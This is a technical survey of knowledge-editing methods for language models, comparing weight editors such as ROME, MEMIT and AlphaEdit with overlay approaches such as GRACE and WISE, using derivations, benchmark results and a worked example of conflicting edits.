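# Separating base and edited knowledge in language models: overlays, conflicting edits and consistency

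## What counts as base knowledge, an edit and an overlay

Knowledge editing means changing individual facts in a large language model's answers without retraining the model. As the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) come to encode many facts. Some of these are wrong from the start, and others go out of date, such as when a country changes its prime minister. Retraining the model for each correction is too expensive, so researchers look for ways to change one answer at a time. They disagree about where the change should be stored.

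The *base* is the model as trained, including the facts its weights encode. An *edit* is a request to change one of its answers. An *overlay* is a separate store of edits that a system consults along with the base and can remove without changing the base. These terms have exact meanings for a database but need more careful definition for a neural network, and much of the argument about editing comes from this difference.

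### Triples, slots and Mira's job

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Mira, employer, Lab M). *MQUAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) defines an edit as a pair of triples with the same subject and relation but different objects, written (s, r, o → o*). The subject-relation pair is a *slot*, and an edit sets its value. Some slots, such as the languages a person speaks, hold many values, while others, such as a birthplace, hold only one.

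A small invented example is enough to show most of what can go wrong. The base holds these facts:

- (Mira, employer, Lab M)
- (Lab M, city, Oslo)
- (Lab N, city, Lyon)
- (Lab P, city, Quito)

The base also holds a birthplace for Mira, but it doesn't matter which one. Edit 1, written as (Mira, employer, Lab M → Lab N), moves her to Lab N. Edit 2 later moves her to Lab P. Mira can have only one employer at a time, so the two edits make a *same-slot conflict*. The notation doesn't settle this conflict, because the old object in edit 2 is Lab N if edit 1 has already taken effect, and Lab M if the system compares each edit with the base.

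After edit 1, four questions are worth asking: "Which lab does Mira work for?" (a rewording), "Where was Mira born?", "Who works at Lab N?" and "Which city does Mira work in?"

### One lookup rule

A database needs a single rule to answer all four. Deng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency-Aware Parameter-Preserving Knowledge Editing Framework for Multi-Hop Question Answering*, use it in CAPE-KG, a system built on a knowledge graph, which is a database of triples joined by shared names. The base layer holds only original triples and the overlay only edits. The rule for any slot is:

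answer(s, r) = the overlay's object, if the overlay has an entry for (s, r); otherwise, the base's object

With edit 1 in the overlay, the slot (Mira, employer) returns Lab N, however the question is phrased. The slot (Mira, birthplace) has no overlay entry, so the system returns the base's answer. Finding the city takes two lookups, first Mira's employer and then that employer's city, and returns Lyon. To find who works at Lab N, the system searches the merged table for that employer and finds Mira. The merge has to hide her old triple, or a search for Lab M's staff would still list her. Deleting the overlay entry restores Lab M. This kind of deletion is called a *rollback*. It removes one earlier edit exactly and leaves the base and the other edits unchanged.

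Edit 2 requires a policy, which can be implemented in one line of code. CAPE-KG gives the current edit precedence within a case and keeps the edits of separate cases in separate overlays.

The rule works because every fact is stored under a pair (s, r) and every query specifies such a pair. Neither is true of a language model. *Overcoming the Impedance Mismatch* (2026) draws the same contrast. It describes knowledge graphs as easy to update locally, whereas transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, store facts in continuous, overlapping form, so changing the weights for one fact often disturbs others.

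### How a network holds a fact

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token through a stack of layers. In every layer an attention step moves information between positions, and a feed-forward step then transforms each position separately. The feed-forward steps account for about two thirds of the weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed to read them as a memory. Leaving out small constant terms, the layer computes

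FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

The layer takes the dot product of the incoming vector x with each row of the matrix K, which is large when the two point the same way. The function f turns each dot product into a coefficient, typically by setting negative ones to zero. The layer then multiplies each row of V by the matching coefficient and returns the sum. The rows of K therefore act as keys and the rows of V as values.

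Geva and colleagues tested this on a 16-layer model with 4,096 such pairs per layer. They sampled 160 keys, collected the training passages that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. One key responded to phrases ending in a time range, and another to text about television shows. But a typical input activated hundreds of keys in each layer, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's combined output had a different top prediction from every individual value.

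Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, therefore treat the layer's second matrix, W, as one shared store. They call the whole activation vector that enters W a *key* and the vector W returns for it a *value*. To find where recall happens, they scrambled the subject's name and restored internal states one at a time to see which brought back the right answer. The middle feed-forward layers mattered most, at the last token of the subject's name.

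What sharing a store does to a fact is easiest to see in the simplest version, which Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, take as their starting point. To store F facts, add them all into one matrix:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + v_F k_Fᵀ

Presenting the key of fact i then returns

W kᵢ = vᵢ (kᵢ · kᵢ) + the sum, over every other fact t, of v_t (k_t · kᵢ)

The first term is the value wanted, and the rest is what Garcia and colleagues call cross-talk. If all keys have length one, Mira's value comes back at full strength, and the value of a colleague whose key has a dot product of 0.1 with hers comes back at a tenth of full strength. If ten such colleagues all work at the same other lab, their values add up to a contribution as large as Mira's.

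On this account, a fact is stored when the right value outscores every alternative, and its margin is the size of that lead. For layers built by hand, with keys and values spread evenly in all directions, Garcia and colleagues prove that the margin is at least 1 − C√(F log F / (m d)), where F is the number of facts, m the width of the layer, d the length of the vectors and C a constant. The guaranteed margin therefore shrinks as a layer stores more facts. Real models spread their vectors less evenly, and clustered keys make cross-talk worse. The closest thing a fact has to an address is a direction in a space crowded with other facts, so there is no separate row that an editor could overwrite.

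Even that direction may not identify the slot. Most language models read from left to right, so at the word "Mira" in "Mira works for" the network has not yet processed "works for". *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) explains that the key in such models therefore reflects the subject and the text before it, and the network selects the relation later, at the end of the prompt. In database terms, the address is closer to (Mira) than to (Mira, employer). The paper also reports that in masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden words using context from both sides, the wording of the relation enters the key in the first layer. The questions about one fact therefore occupy a region of the space, and an edit works only for questions whose keys fall inside the region it covers.

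### Three problems in place of one rule

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, state what an edited model f* should do with an input x, given the original model f and an edit that asks for the answer y*:

f*(x) = y* if x is in scope; f(x) if x is out of scope

This has the same form as the database rule, but the condition is different. In the database, a computer can check whether the overlay has an entry for (s, r). Here, the condition depends on the edit's *scope*, the set of questions whose answers it should change, which is open-ended and can't be listed in advance.

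So the system has to recognise the slot from free text. In a system with an overlay, a *router* does this by deciding whether a stored edit applies to the current input. Even with a clean table of triples, CAPE-KG can only estimate which slot a question refers to. It breaks the question into sub-questions, scores the names that each might refer to, keeps those scoring at least 0.6, and uses a language model to choose if none does. When an edit is stored in the weights, there is no separate router, and the model recognises the slot by matching keys.

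Recognizing that an edit applies to a question doesn't help if the model still gives the base's answer. The weights still encode Lab M, and the model may still answer "Lab M" when the editor puts "Mira works for Lab N" before the question. Yao and colleagues tested IKE, an editor that works this way, on facts from a standard dataset. It produced the new answer almost every time with the model GPT-J and 67 percent of the time with T5-XL.

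The edit also has to leave everything else unchanged. A change to an answer outside its scope is a *leak*. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) edited facts in three models with MEMIT, a method that rewrites weights, and then asked about other relations of the same subjects. In 70 to 75 percent of cases the model favoured the edit's new object over the correct answer, as if "Lab N" had become the most likely answer to a question about Mira's birthplace. When they kept the relation and changed the subject, this happened in about 18 to 21 percent of cases. One would expect this difference if the key identifies Mira and not her employer. Yao and colleagues found much less leakage in an older model, GPT-J, where MEMIT scored about 87 percent on leaving a subject's other attributes unchanged.

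Reducing one of these problems can make another worse. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined an editor trained only to produce the new answer. It did so 87.1 percent of the time but preserved only 41.0 percent of neighbouring facts, because it had learned to omit the examples that protected those facts from its prompts.

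### Four measures, three datasets

Researchers score edits with four measures, each a share of test questions.

| Measure | Other names | Test question after edit 1 | Answer wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success | reliability, efficacy | "Mira's employer is …" | Lab N |
| Generalization | generality, paraphrase score | "Which lab does Mira work for?" | Lab N |
| Locality | specificity | "Where was Mira born?" | the base's answer, unchanged |
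| Portability | | "Which city does Mira work in?" | Lyon |

Portability needs its own line because the scope equation does not cover it. The equation allows only the new object or the old answer, and the right answer to the city question is neither Lab N nor Oslo. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes two common kinds of dependent question. Questions about a neighbouring relation combine the edited fact with one the base already holds, as the city question does. Questions about a reversed relation go from the object back to the subject, as in "Who works at Lab N?" A lab has many employees, so a fair test can only check whether Mira is among the names given. Yao and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing relations that pair one subject with one object. Wang and colleagues instead count dependent questions under generality, which can hide the fact that a model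 handles rewordings but fails at everything else.

Papers define edit success differently. Yao and colleagues require the new object to be the model's top answer. Meng and colleagues, on their own dataset, require only that it be more probable than the old one. By that second criterion, an edit changing Mira's employer from Lab M to Lab N would succeed even if the model's top answer were a hospital, as long as Lab N was more probable than Lab M.

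Three datasets supply most of the test questions. ZsRE is derived from *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (Levy, Seo and colleagues, 2017), which attached everyday questions to relation slots. The version used in editing research gives each fact a rewording and an unrelated question. CounterFact, from Meng and colleagues, contains 21,919 records, each with a false statement to insert, rewordings of it, and prompts about neighbouring subjects for which the old object is true. For edit 1, a neighbour would be another person who works at Lab M and whose employer should stay the same after the edit. MQuAKE, from Zhong and colleagues, tests portability with questions that chain two to four facts. It has 9,218 cases with invented edits and 1,868 with real changes. In 2024 Zhong and colleagues repaired the 3,000-case subset they recommend for experiments because some of the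 knowledge in it conflicted.

The choice of dataset can determine whether a test detects damage. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, wrote 2,000 edits from each of two datasets into the weights of Llama3-8B. The locality score barely changed on ZsRE, from 31.9 to 32.9, but fell from 89.5 to 69.0 on CounterFact. Meng and colleagues had already warned that ZsRE's unrelated questions are too far from the edit to reveal much damage. Ye and colleagues found the heaviest leaking in other facts about the edit's subject, such as Mira's birthplace, which neither dataset's standard locality test covers.

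### Three positions

One approach writes edits into the base weights, as ROME does for a single fact and MEMIT for thousands. A second leaves the base weights unchanged and adds an overlay inside the network, as GRACE does with a stored list of keys and values. A third keeps edits outside the network as readable records, as SERAC does, with a classifier that decides whether a record applies. Defenders of these approaches disagree about whether an edit affects unrelated answers, which edit takes precedence when two give the same slot different values, and whether the model's other knowledge becomes consistent with the edit.

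## The case for writing edits into the base weights

An edit written into the base weights leaves nothing else to maintain. The edited model has the same size and shape as the base, so any program that used the old model can use the new one unchanged. *K-Edit* (Markowitz, Ramakrishna et al., 2025) makes this its main argument for what it calls direct model editing. It argues that systems that look edits up change how people have to use the model. MeLLo, for example, keeps its edits in a database, prompts the model to break each question into sub-questions, and searches the database for each one. This takes several calls, adds delay and alters the model's behaviour on tasks other than question answering.

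In *ManiEdit*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object to overlays mainly because an overlay can only help when its router recognises the question, and they argue that routers tend to miss rewordings. The overlay's store also has to be moved with the model, and it grows. MELO, an overlay that gives each edit its own small block of extra weights, needs more storage and more routing with every edit.

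A fact written into the weights needs no router, because the model's own keys match the relevant prompts to it. It is also stored in the feed-forward layers where Meng and colleagues found that the model recalls its other facts. Defenders hope the model will then use the new fact as it uses the old ones, though Markowitz and colleagues concede that existing weight edits largely fail on multi-step questions.

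Some evidence supports the complaint about routers. Liu and colleagues wrote 354 passages, one after another, into Llama3-8B-Instruct and scored how closely its answers matched the target text. When questions kept their original wording, the overlay GRACE scored 52.6 and ManiEdit, which writes to the weights, scored 30.0. When they reworded the questions, GRACE fell to 21.1 and ManiEdit scored 35.3. Across three benchmarks and two models, ManiEdit came first on reworded questions in 17 of 18 comparisons with overlays and external stores. On detailed sub-questions about the same 354 passages, however, SERAC scored 42.4 and ManiEdit 32.7.

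*EvoEdit* (Lyu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much worse result for GRACE, with an edit success of 7.83 percent after 10,000 edits to Llama3-8B. But Suresh and Hariharan measured 7.80 percent on the same dataset before making any edits. GRACE's stored edits therefore hardly ever took effect in the *EvoEdit* run, and a badly set matching threshold could explain this as easily as a weakness of overlays.

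### Three ways to choose the update

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all change the matrix W that turns keys into values, and they start in the same way. For edit 1, the editor runs the model on "Mira works for" and records the key k at the last token of her name. It then searches for a vector that, when added to the layer's output, makes "Lab N" as probable as possible. Adding that vector to the current output gives the target value v. The gap the edit has to close is

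r = v − Wk

The editor now needs an update Δ that satisfies Δk = r, at least approximately. Infinitely many matrices satisfy this, and the methods differ in which one they choose and therefore in what they preserve.

ROME picks the update that disturbs ordinary text least. Let Σ be the average of qqᵀ over the keys q from a large sample of text. If a is one row of Δ, written as a column, then aᵀΣa is the average squared change in one entry of the layer's output. ROME minimises this for every row, subject to a·k = rᵢ, where rᵢ is the matching entry of r. The standard method for minimising under a constraint gives Σa = μk for some number μ. Hence a = μΣ⁻¹k, and the constraint fixes μ at rᵢ / (kᵀΣ⁻¹k). Stacking the rows gives

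Δ = r (Σ⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀΣ⁻¹k)

Multiplying the update by k gives r, so the edit closes the gap exactly. The update is a single column times a single row, so it is called rank-one. Suresh and Hariharan's simpler formula is the case where Σ is the identity matrix. Liu and colleagues prove that the smallest possible disturbance is ‖r‖² / (kᵀΣ⁻¹k), so an edit causes the least disturbance when its key points in a direction that rarely occurs in ordinary text.

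ROME limits the average change across keys, but it doesn't specifically protect any individual fact, including earlier edits. In the simple case where Σ is the identity and keys have length one, Mira's shift spreads to other keys in proportion to their overlap with hers, as cross-talk does. Any other question that produces Mira's key gets the full shift.

MEMIT writes many edits at once. Put their keys in the columns of K₁, their gaps in the columns of R, and a sample of keys whose values should stay put in K₀. Lyu and colleagues give 100,000 random Wikipedia triples as a typical sample. MEMIT then minimises

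‖ΔK₁ − R‖² + ‖ΔK₀‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives (ΔK₁ − R)K₁ᵀ + ΔK₀K₀ᵀ = 0, and so

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (K₁K₁ᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹

MEMIT compromises between making the edits and preserving the sampled base facts, so the edits may fall a little short and the base facts may move a little. It also spreads the change over several layers in roughly equal parts so that no single matrix changes much. Edits in the same batch constrain one another because the method solves for them together, but the formula has no term for earlier batches.

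AlphaEdit, by Fang and colleagues (2025), turns the protection of the base into a constraint. The eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ are directions in the space of keys, and each eigenvalue measures how heavily the sampled keys use that direction. AlphaEdit keeps only the directions with eigenvalues near zero and builds a matrix P that projects onto them. Then PK₀ = 0, and an update D that satisfies D = DP can't move any sampled fact, since DK₀ = DPK₀ = 0. Among such updates it minimises

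‖DK₁ − R‖² + ‖DKₚ‖² + λ‖D‖²

where Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits and λ sets a price on large updates. Setting the derivative to zero within the allowed directions, and using DP = D, gives

D = R K₁ᵀP (K₁K₁ᵀP + KₚKₚᵀP + λI)⁻¹

This protects the sampled base facts firmly, but it protects earlier edits only with a penalty that the new edit can outweigh. Even the protection for base facts is approximate in practice, because eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero and the editor has to choose a cut-off.

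### What a second team found when it ran AlphaEdit

Suresh and Hariharan ran AlphaEdit's released code on the original paper's three models, writing 2,000 facts in batches of 100. On CounterFact, edit success rose from 8–22 percent to above 99 percent in every model, and generalization reached 93–96 percent. Both results closely match the original paper's. CounterFact locality fell in Llama3-8B, which is consistent with AlphaEdit's proof. The proof covers only the keys in the sample, and a neighbour's key can lie partly outside the directions those keys span.

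The results for generated text did not replicate. One measure compares what the model writes about a subject with reference text about the new object. The original paper reports 32.4 on it for the edited Llama3-8B, but Suresh and Hariharan got 3.4, and their edited model produced incoherent text. They found a likely fault in the code that generates the text, but replacing that code seemed to help only the unedited model, and they couldn't tell whether the remaining damage came from the software or from the edits. This matters because they use the looser test of edit success, which a model can pass even when its text is incoherent.

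AlphaEdit's success also depended on the model. It worked on Qwen2.5-3B, with 99.8 percent edit success on CounterFact, and on two small Llama 3.2 models, but success stayed below 50 percent on Phi-3 and Gemma-2. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that these two models' architectures are the cause. Gemma-2, for instance, rescales each feed-forward output before passing it on, so an update computed for the unscaled output doesn't have the intended effect.

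Suresh and Hariharan then continued to 10,000 edits. At 5,000, edit success on CounterFact had fallen to 48 or 49 percent in all four models they tested. At 10,000, it was still at that level in two models but had risen to 69 percent in Llama3-8B and 98 percent in GPT-J. This recovery is hard to explain if the layer had run out of free directions, and they leave open whether it is an artefact of the evaluation. The Llama3-8B figure looks more reliable, since Lyu and colleagues got 67 percent for the same model and number of edits. General ability also declined, with Llama3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, falling from about 0.6 to near 0.1.

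Averages over thousands of edits don't show which ones the model lost, so Lyu and colleagues tracked the first 100 edits that AlphaEdit wrote into Llama3-8B. After 2,000 edits, accuracy on those 100 had dropped by 53 percent on the original prompts and 34 percent on rewordings. Their method, EvoEdit, updates P after every edit so that it protects the keys of earlier edits as strictly as the base sample. With EvoEdit, the drops were 2 percent and 7 percent.

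### Edits that share a subject

The losses point to the main objection to this approach, which is that edits in the same matrix share weights and change each other's values when their keys overlap.

Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, tested multiple edits to the same subject, where the overlap should be greatest. CounterFact is of little use for this because it averages 1.1 edits per subject, so they built S²RKE, a benchmark with 22,064 edits to 4,503 subjects. It pairs each subject with several relations. For example, an editor might change Mira's birthplace and then her employer. Such edits don't contradict each other, and a database would store them separately.

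In their central experiment, Duan and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and LLaMA-2 7B with ROME, MEMIT and PMET (a refinement of MEMIT). They made a sequence of edits and then scored the first one. The last edit had either the same subject as the first or a different one, and they repeated each configuration 30 times with fresh edits. The first edit scored much lower when the last one shared its subject.

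Duan and colleagues propose that edits to the same subject interfere because their keys are so similar. All three editors take the key from the last token of the subject's name, so two edits about Mira get nearly the same key whatever the relation. When they made pairs of edits to GPT-J with MEMIT, the keys for a shared subject had a cosine similarity (the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length one) close to 1, and the first edit succeeded far less often than when the subjects differed. Three other editors that don't work this way showed little sensitivity to shared subjects, but they were weaker to begin with, so their success rates had less room to fall.

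Edits about different things can also interfere with each other, because many small overlaps add up. Liu and colleagues measured this in one layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using the 1,427 keys from 500 passages. With no protection for earlier edits, the median update acted about nine times as strongly on all the earlier keys combined as on its own keys. Their constraint on earlier keys cut this ratio to 0.3.

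### How much of the gap stays open

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaEdit+*, a different team from ManiEdit's, work out what overlap costs the newer edit. They define the conflict between a key k and a set of keys as the largest cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between k and any key q in the set:

s = max |k · q| / (‖k‖ ‖q‖)

It runs from 0, when k is perpendicular to every key in the set, to 1, when k lies along the same line as one of them. The shortfall is the share of the gap r that remains after AlphaEdit makes the edit.

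Take overlap with the base first. There is one edit, with a key of length one and no earlier edits. Let u = Pk be the part of the key that lies in the free directions. Since D = DP, the update acts on k only through u, and the best update has the form D = c r uᵀ for some number c. The quantity to minimise is then ‖r‖² times

(1 − c‖u‖²)² + λc²‖u‖²

Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives c = 1 / (λ + ‖u‖²). The share left open is 1 − c‖u‖², which equals

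λ / (λ + ‖u‖²) = λ / (λ + 1 − s²)

The last step uses ‖u‖² = 1 − s², which is exact when there is a single preserved key. With more than one, ‖u‖² can be smaller, which leaves more of the gap open. This result agrees with the lemma in *AlphaEdit+*, but the paper prints the update with λ instead of 1 in the numerator of c. With λ = 0.2 and no overlap, the printed update would leave 83 percent of the gap open. The derivation confirms the lemma's figure of 17 percent.

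For overlap with an earlier edit, let p be that edit's key, also of length one, and let s = k · p. Suppose neither key overlaps with the preserved ones. The update now has the form D = r aᵀ, and AlphaEdit chooses the vector a to minimise

(1 − a·k)² + (a·p)² + λ‖a‖²

Write g = 1 − a·k for the share of the gap left open, and h = a·p for the share of the change that lands on the earlier key. Setting the derivative to zero gives λa = gk − hp. Taking the dot product of both sides with k, and then with p, gives

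(1 + λ)g = λ + sh

(1 + λ)h = sg

Substituting the second equation into the first gives the formula in *AlphaEdit+*:

g = λ(λ + 1) / ((λ + 1)² − s²)

With λ = 0.2, the two formulas give these shares:

| Overlap s | Left open, overlap with a preserved key | Left open, overlap with an earlier edit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

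AlphaEdit can't make an edit whose key fully overlaps a preserved key, because it blocks the only direction of weight change that could produce it. An earlier edit opposes the new one but doesn't block it.

Measured scores fall more gently than this. As s rose from 0.5–0.6 to 0.9–1.0, AlphaEdit's overall score dropped by an average of 11.8 percent for overlap with the base and 10.6 percent for overlap with earlier edits. This makes sense because an answer can change before its value has moved all the way to the target.

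### Mira's second edit

Edit 1 has moved Mira to Lab N, and edit 2 should now move her to Lab P. Both edits take their key from her name, so s is close to 1. The first term of AlphaEdit's objective pulls the value at that key towards Lab P, while the second term, which protects earlier edits, holds it at Lab N. With λ = 0.2, the value moves only 45 percent of the way to Lab P. Making λ smaller hardly helps, because at s = 1 the remaining share of the distance is (1 + λ) / (2 + λ), which is always more than half. If the objective gives earlier edits a weight β, the remaining share becomes (β + λ) / (1 + β + λ), which grows with β. *AlphaEdit+* uses β = 100 in its main experiments. For keys of length one, and before the paper's correction for overlap, that weight would leave 99 percent of the distance remaining.

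The term that protects earlier edits therefore also protects the one that edit 2 is meant to replace. AlphaEdit cannot tell them apart because Kₚ records keys, not slots. If an editor had also corrected Mira's birthplace, that edit should survive and the old employer edit should be replaced, but the two have nearly the same key. An engineer could remove the old employer edit from Kₚ before writing the new one, but would need a list of past edits by slot, which is the kind of growing store this approach was supposed to avoid. Even then, protecting the birthplace edit would still preserve the value it shares with the old employer edit.

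Other weight editors balance the old and new edits differently. ROME closes the new gap exactly, so edit 2 succeeds but damages the birthplace edit in the way Duan and colleagues measured. EvoEdit protects earlier edits even more strongly than AlphaEdit does. Once it has removed the direction of Mira's key from P, a second edit with exactly the same key has no free direction left and changes nothing. EvoEdit's good results on early edits don't test this case, and Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets don't control for how closely successive edits are related. Markowitz and colleagues point out that MultiCounterFact, a version of CounterFact for large batches, even excludes two edits to the same subject and relation. Weight editing also doesn't allow a clean rollback, because each later update starts from weights that earlier ones have already changed.

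### What AlphaEdit+ changes

*AlphaEdit+* adds three fixes. To handle overlap with the base, it allows edits along some of the forbidden directions, starting with those the sampled keys use least, and stops when the objective no longer improves enough. To handle overlap with earlier edits, it multiplies each earlier edit's penalty by 1 − s, where s is that edit's overlap with the new edits. The third fix is for edits whose gap r is unusually large, which the paper calls inconsistency. For the 20% of edits with the largest gaps, it first uses the midpoint between the current value and the target as an intermediate target, then moves this towards the final target over up to ten rounds, checking a validation set after each.

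The team built a dataset for each problem. AlphaSet1 has high overlap with the base (an average s of 0.79), AlphaSet2 has high overlap with earlier edits (0.81), and AlphaSet3 has large gaps. Each contains 200 or 300 hard cases among 800 or 1,200 ordinary ones from ZsRE. Edit success is measured by the stricter standard, under which the new object must be the model's top answer.

| Edit success, AlphaEdit → AlphaEdit+ | GPT2-XL | GPT-J | LLaMA3-8B |
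|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaSet1 | 78.7 → 98.7 | 97.2 → 99.8 | 87.8 → 95.6 |
| AlphaSet2 | 88.3 → 96.8 | 96.0 → 99.1 | 84.4 → 92.5 |
| AlphaSet3 | 79.1 → 85.8 | 92.9 → 95.7 | 90.9 → 94.9 |

The gains are consistent, though the largest is partly due to AlphaEdit's poor performance in GPT2-XL, where an older editor, PRUNE, reached 92.5 percent on AlphaSet1. Removing only the overlap weighting lowered edit success on the combined data by 2 to 4 points. On real changes from after LLaMA3's training, which nobody had selected for overlap, the full method raised edit success from 96.6 to 98.2 percent. It took a little over twice as long as AlphaEdit on GPT2-XL, mostly because of the repeated rounds for large gaps.

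Two of the repairs weaken protection, but locality on the three AlphaSets stayed level or rose by up to about two points. These sets draw mostly on ZsRE, whose locality test is weak. On CounterFact, which is a stronger test, AlphaEdit+ also did slightly better, with a locality of 70.2 percent against 67.5 in LLaMA3 after 2,000 edits. The effect on earlier edits is less clear, because an average over all edits can hide the loss of a few that share a subject with later ones.

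The formula shows why that loss is likely. For Mira's second employer edit, s is near 1, so the weight 1 − s removes almost all of edit 1's protection, and the share of the gap left open falls from 0.55 to 0.17. An editor wants this for her employer, but her corrected birthplace has the same key and loses its protection too.

*AlphaEdit+* uses "conflict" to mean an overlap of keys, which can occur without any contradiction between facts. Two edits that give Mira the same employer in different words have an s near 1. In the paper's example from AlphaSet2, both records contain a question about whom the mineral karlite is named after, and both list the same replacement, "Karl-Karl", although their answer fields name different people. A real contradiction can also have a low s. Suppose one edit gives Mira's employer as Lab P and another gives Lab N's full-time director as Mira. The two can't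 both be true, but the first takes its key from "Mira" and the second from "Lab N", so an editor that checks only for overlapping keys could write both without detecting the contradiction.

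## The case for an overlay inside the network

A weight editor has trouble handling Mira's second job because both edits are stored in the same matrix as much of the base model's information about her. The alternative is to freeze that matrix and attach a separate component that holds only edits. This component works on activation vectors inside the network, so the user's prompt doesn't change.

When an input doesn't trigger the overlay, the network runs exactly the base model's computation, so the answer can't change. This guarantee holds for every such input, unlike AlphaEdit's, which covers only the keys in its sample. The edits can do damage only on inputs that trigger the overlay, though some inputs may trigger it by mistake. An engineer can also switch off the whole overlay to restore the original model, or send the edits to anyone who has the same base. In some designs, the engineer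 can list the edits and remove them individually.

How much of this a system achieves depends on what it uses as an address, what it stores at each address, and what the model does when no address matches.

### GRACE: a list of keys, values and radii

*Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) describes the overlay most like a database table. GRACE is meant to correct a deployed model one error at a time, using only the failed input and the right answer. It wraps one layer of the frozen model and keeps a list of entries, called a codebook. Each entry has a key, a value, a radius and the edit's target answer.

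The key is the activation vector that enters the layer when the model reads the edited prompt. The value is a vector that replaces the layer's output. To find it, GRACE starts from a random vector and adjusts it over 100 training steps so that the model gives the new answer. The radius sets how far an input can be from the key and still trigger the entry.

For each new input, GRACE finds the nearest key. If the input is within that key's radius, the stored value replaces the layer's output. Otherwise the output is unchanged. In models that generate text, GRACE makes the replacement at the prompt's final token. By then the network has processed both the subject and the relation, so edits to Mira's employer and birthplace can have different keys, whereas AlphaEdit gives them nearly the same key.

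Three rules govern new edits. Let d be the distance from the new prompt to the nearest key, ε that key's radius, and ε₀ the radius of a new entry.

- **Add:** if d > ε + ε₀, GRACE stores a new entry with radius ε₀.
- **Expand:** if d ≤ ε + ε₀ and the nearest key already gives the requested answer, GRACE raises that key's radius to ε + ε₀ and stores no new entry.
- **Split:** if d ≤ ε + ε₀ and the answers differ, GRACE sets the nearest key's radius to d/2 and stores a new entry, also with radius d/2.

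Take ε₀ = 1 and suppose that edit 1 arrives as "Mira works for". GRACE stores key 1 with radius 1 and a value that produces Lab N. Edit 2 then arrives as "Mira's employer is", at a distance of 1.2 from key 1. Since 1.2 is less than 1 + 1 and Lab P differs from Lab N, GRACE splits the space and gives both keys a radius of 0.6. Three rewordings of the employer question might then fare as follows:

| Distance to key 1 | Distance to key 2 | Answer after edit 1 | Answer after edit 2 |
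|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | Lab N | Lab N |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | Lab N | Lab P |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | Lab N | Lab M |

The model now gives three different employers depending on the wording, including the base model's answer, which edit 1 had already corrected. Splitting makes sense when nearby prompts are different questions, but GRACE also splits when one edit should replace another, because its entries record answers but not the slots they fill.

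The printed formula can also enlarge a radius, although Hartvigsen and colleagues describe a split as reducing it. If a third edit with yet another answer is 1.4 from key 2, it causes a split because 1.4 is less than 0.6 + 1, and key 2's radius grows from 0.6 to 0.7.

Now suppose edit 2 uses exactly the same prompt as edit 1. The layers before the codebook are frozen, so the prompt produces the same activation and d = 0. The answers differ, so GRACE splits and both radii become 0/2 = 0. An entry applies only when the distance is strictly less than the radius, so neither edit applies and the model outputs Lab M again. Changing the test to "less than or equal to" would leave two keys tied for nearest, and a search that returns the first match would return Lab N, the outdated edit. The simplest fix is to add a rule that overwrites the old value when the two keys are identical.

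Hartvigsen and colleagues tested GRACE on long sequences of corrections. In one test, they made 1,000 ZsRE edits to a T5 model with 60 million weights. The edited model's F1 score, which measures overlap with the reference answer, was 0.96 on the edited questions. On a sample of its original test questions, the score fell from 0.72 to 0.69, which shows that some unrelated questions fell inside a radius. The codebook needed only 137 keys for the 1,000 edits, because many edits expanded an existing entry. When they corrected 1,392 sentences in biographies written by a language model, GRACE needed 1,341 keys, since nearly every corrected sentence was unique. The codebook made the T5 model about 1.3 times slower, and this slowdown stayed flat as the codebook grew to about 4,500 entries.

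### WISE: a second copy of one matrix

GRACE performs much worse on rewordings in tests by Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*. They wrote ZsRE edits into LLaMA-2-7B one after another and compared GRACE with their own overlay, WISE. All figures are percentages:

| Number of edits | GRACE, edit success | GRACE, generalization | WISE, edit success | WISE, generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
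| 1 | 99 | 36 | 98 | 92 |
| 10 | 96 | 16 | 94 | 88 |
| 100 | 96 | 15 | 90 | 81 |
| 1,000 | 93 | 8 | 77 | 72 |

Both systems kept locality at 100 percent throughout, though ZsRE's locality questions are an easy test. After the same sequence of 1,000 edits, ROME and MEMIT had edit success rates of 1 and 4 percent. Wang and colleagues conclude that GRACE memorises prompts and doesn't generalise from them. Hartvigsen and colleagues had found that GRACE did better on unseen rewordings in T5, especially with larger radii and in the middle layers, though it didn't generalise at all in the last layer they tested. GRACE's poor generalisation therefore depends partly on which layer holds the codebook and how wide its radii are.

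WISE stores edits in weights, but not in the base's weights. It copies W, the second feed-forward matrix of one layer in the middle or later part of the network, and trains only the copy, W′. For an input whose activation vector entering the matrix is k, it computes

Δ(k) = ‖(W′ − W)k‖

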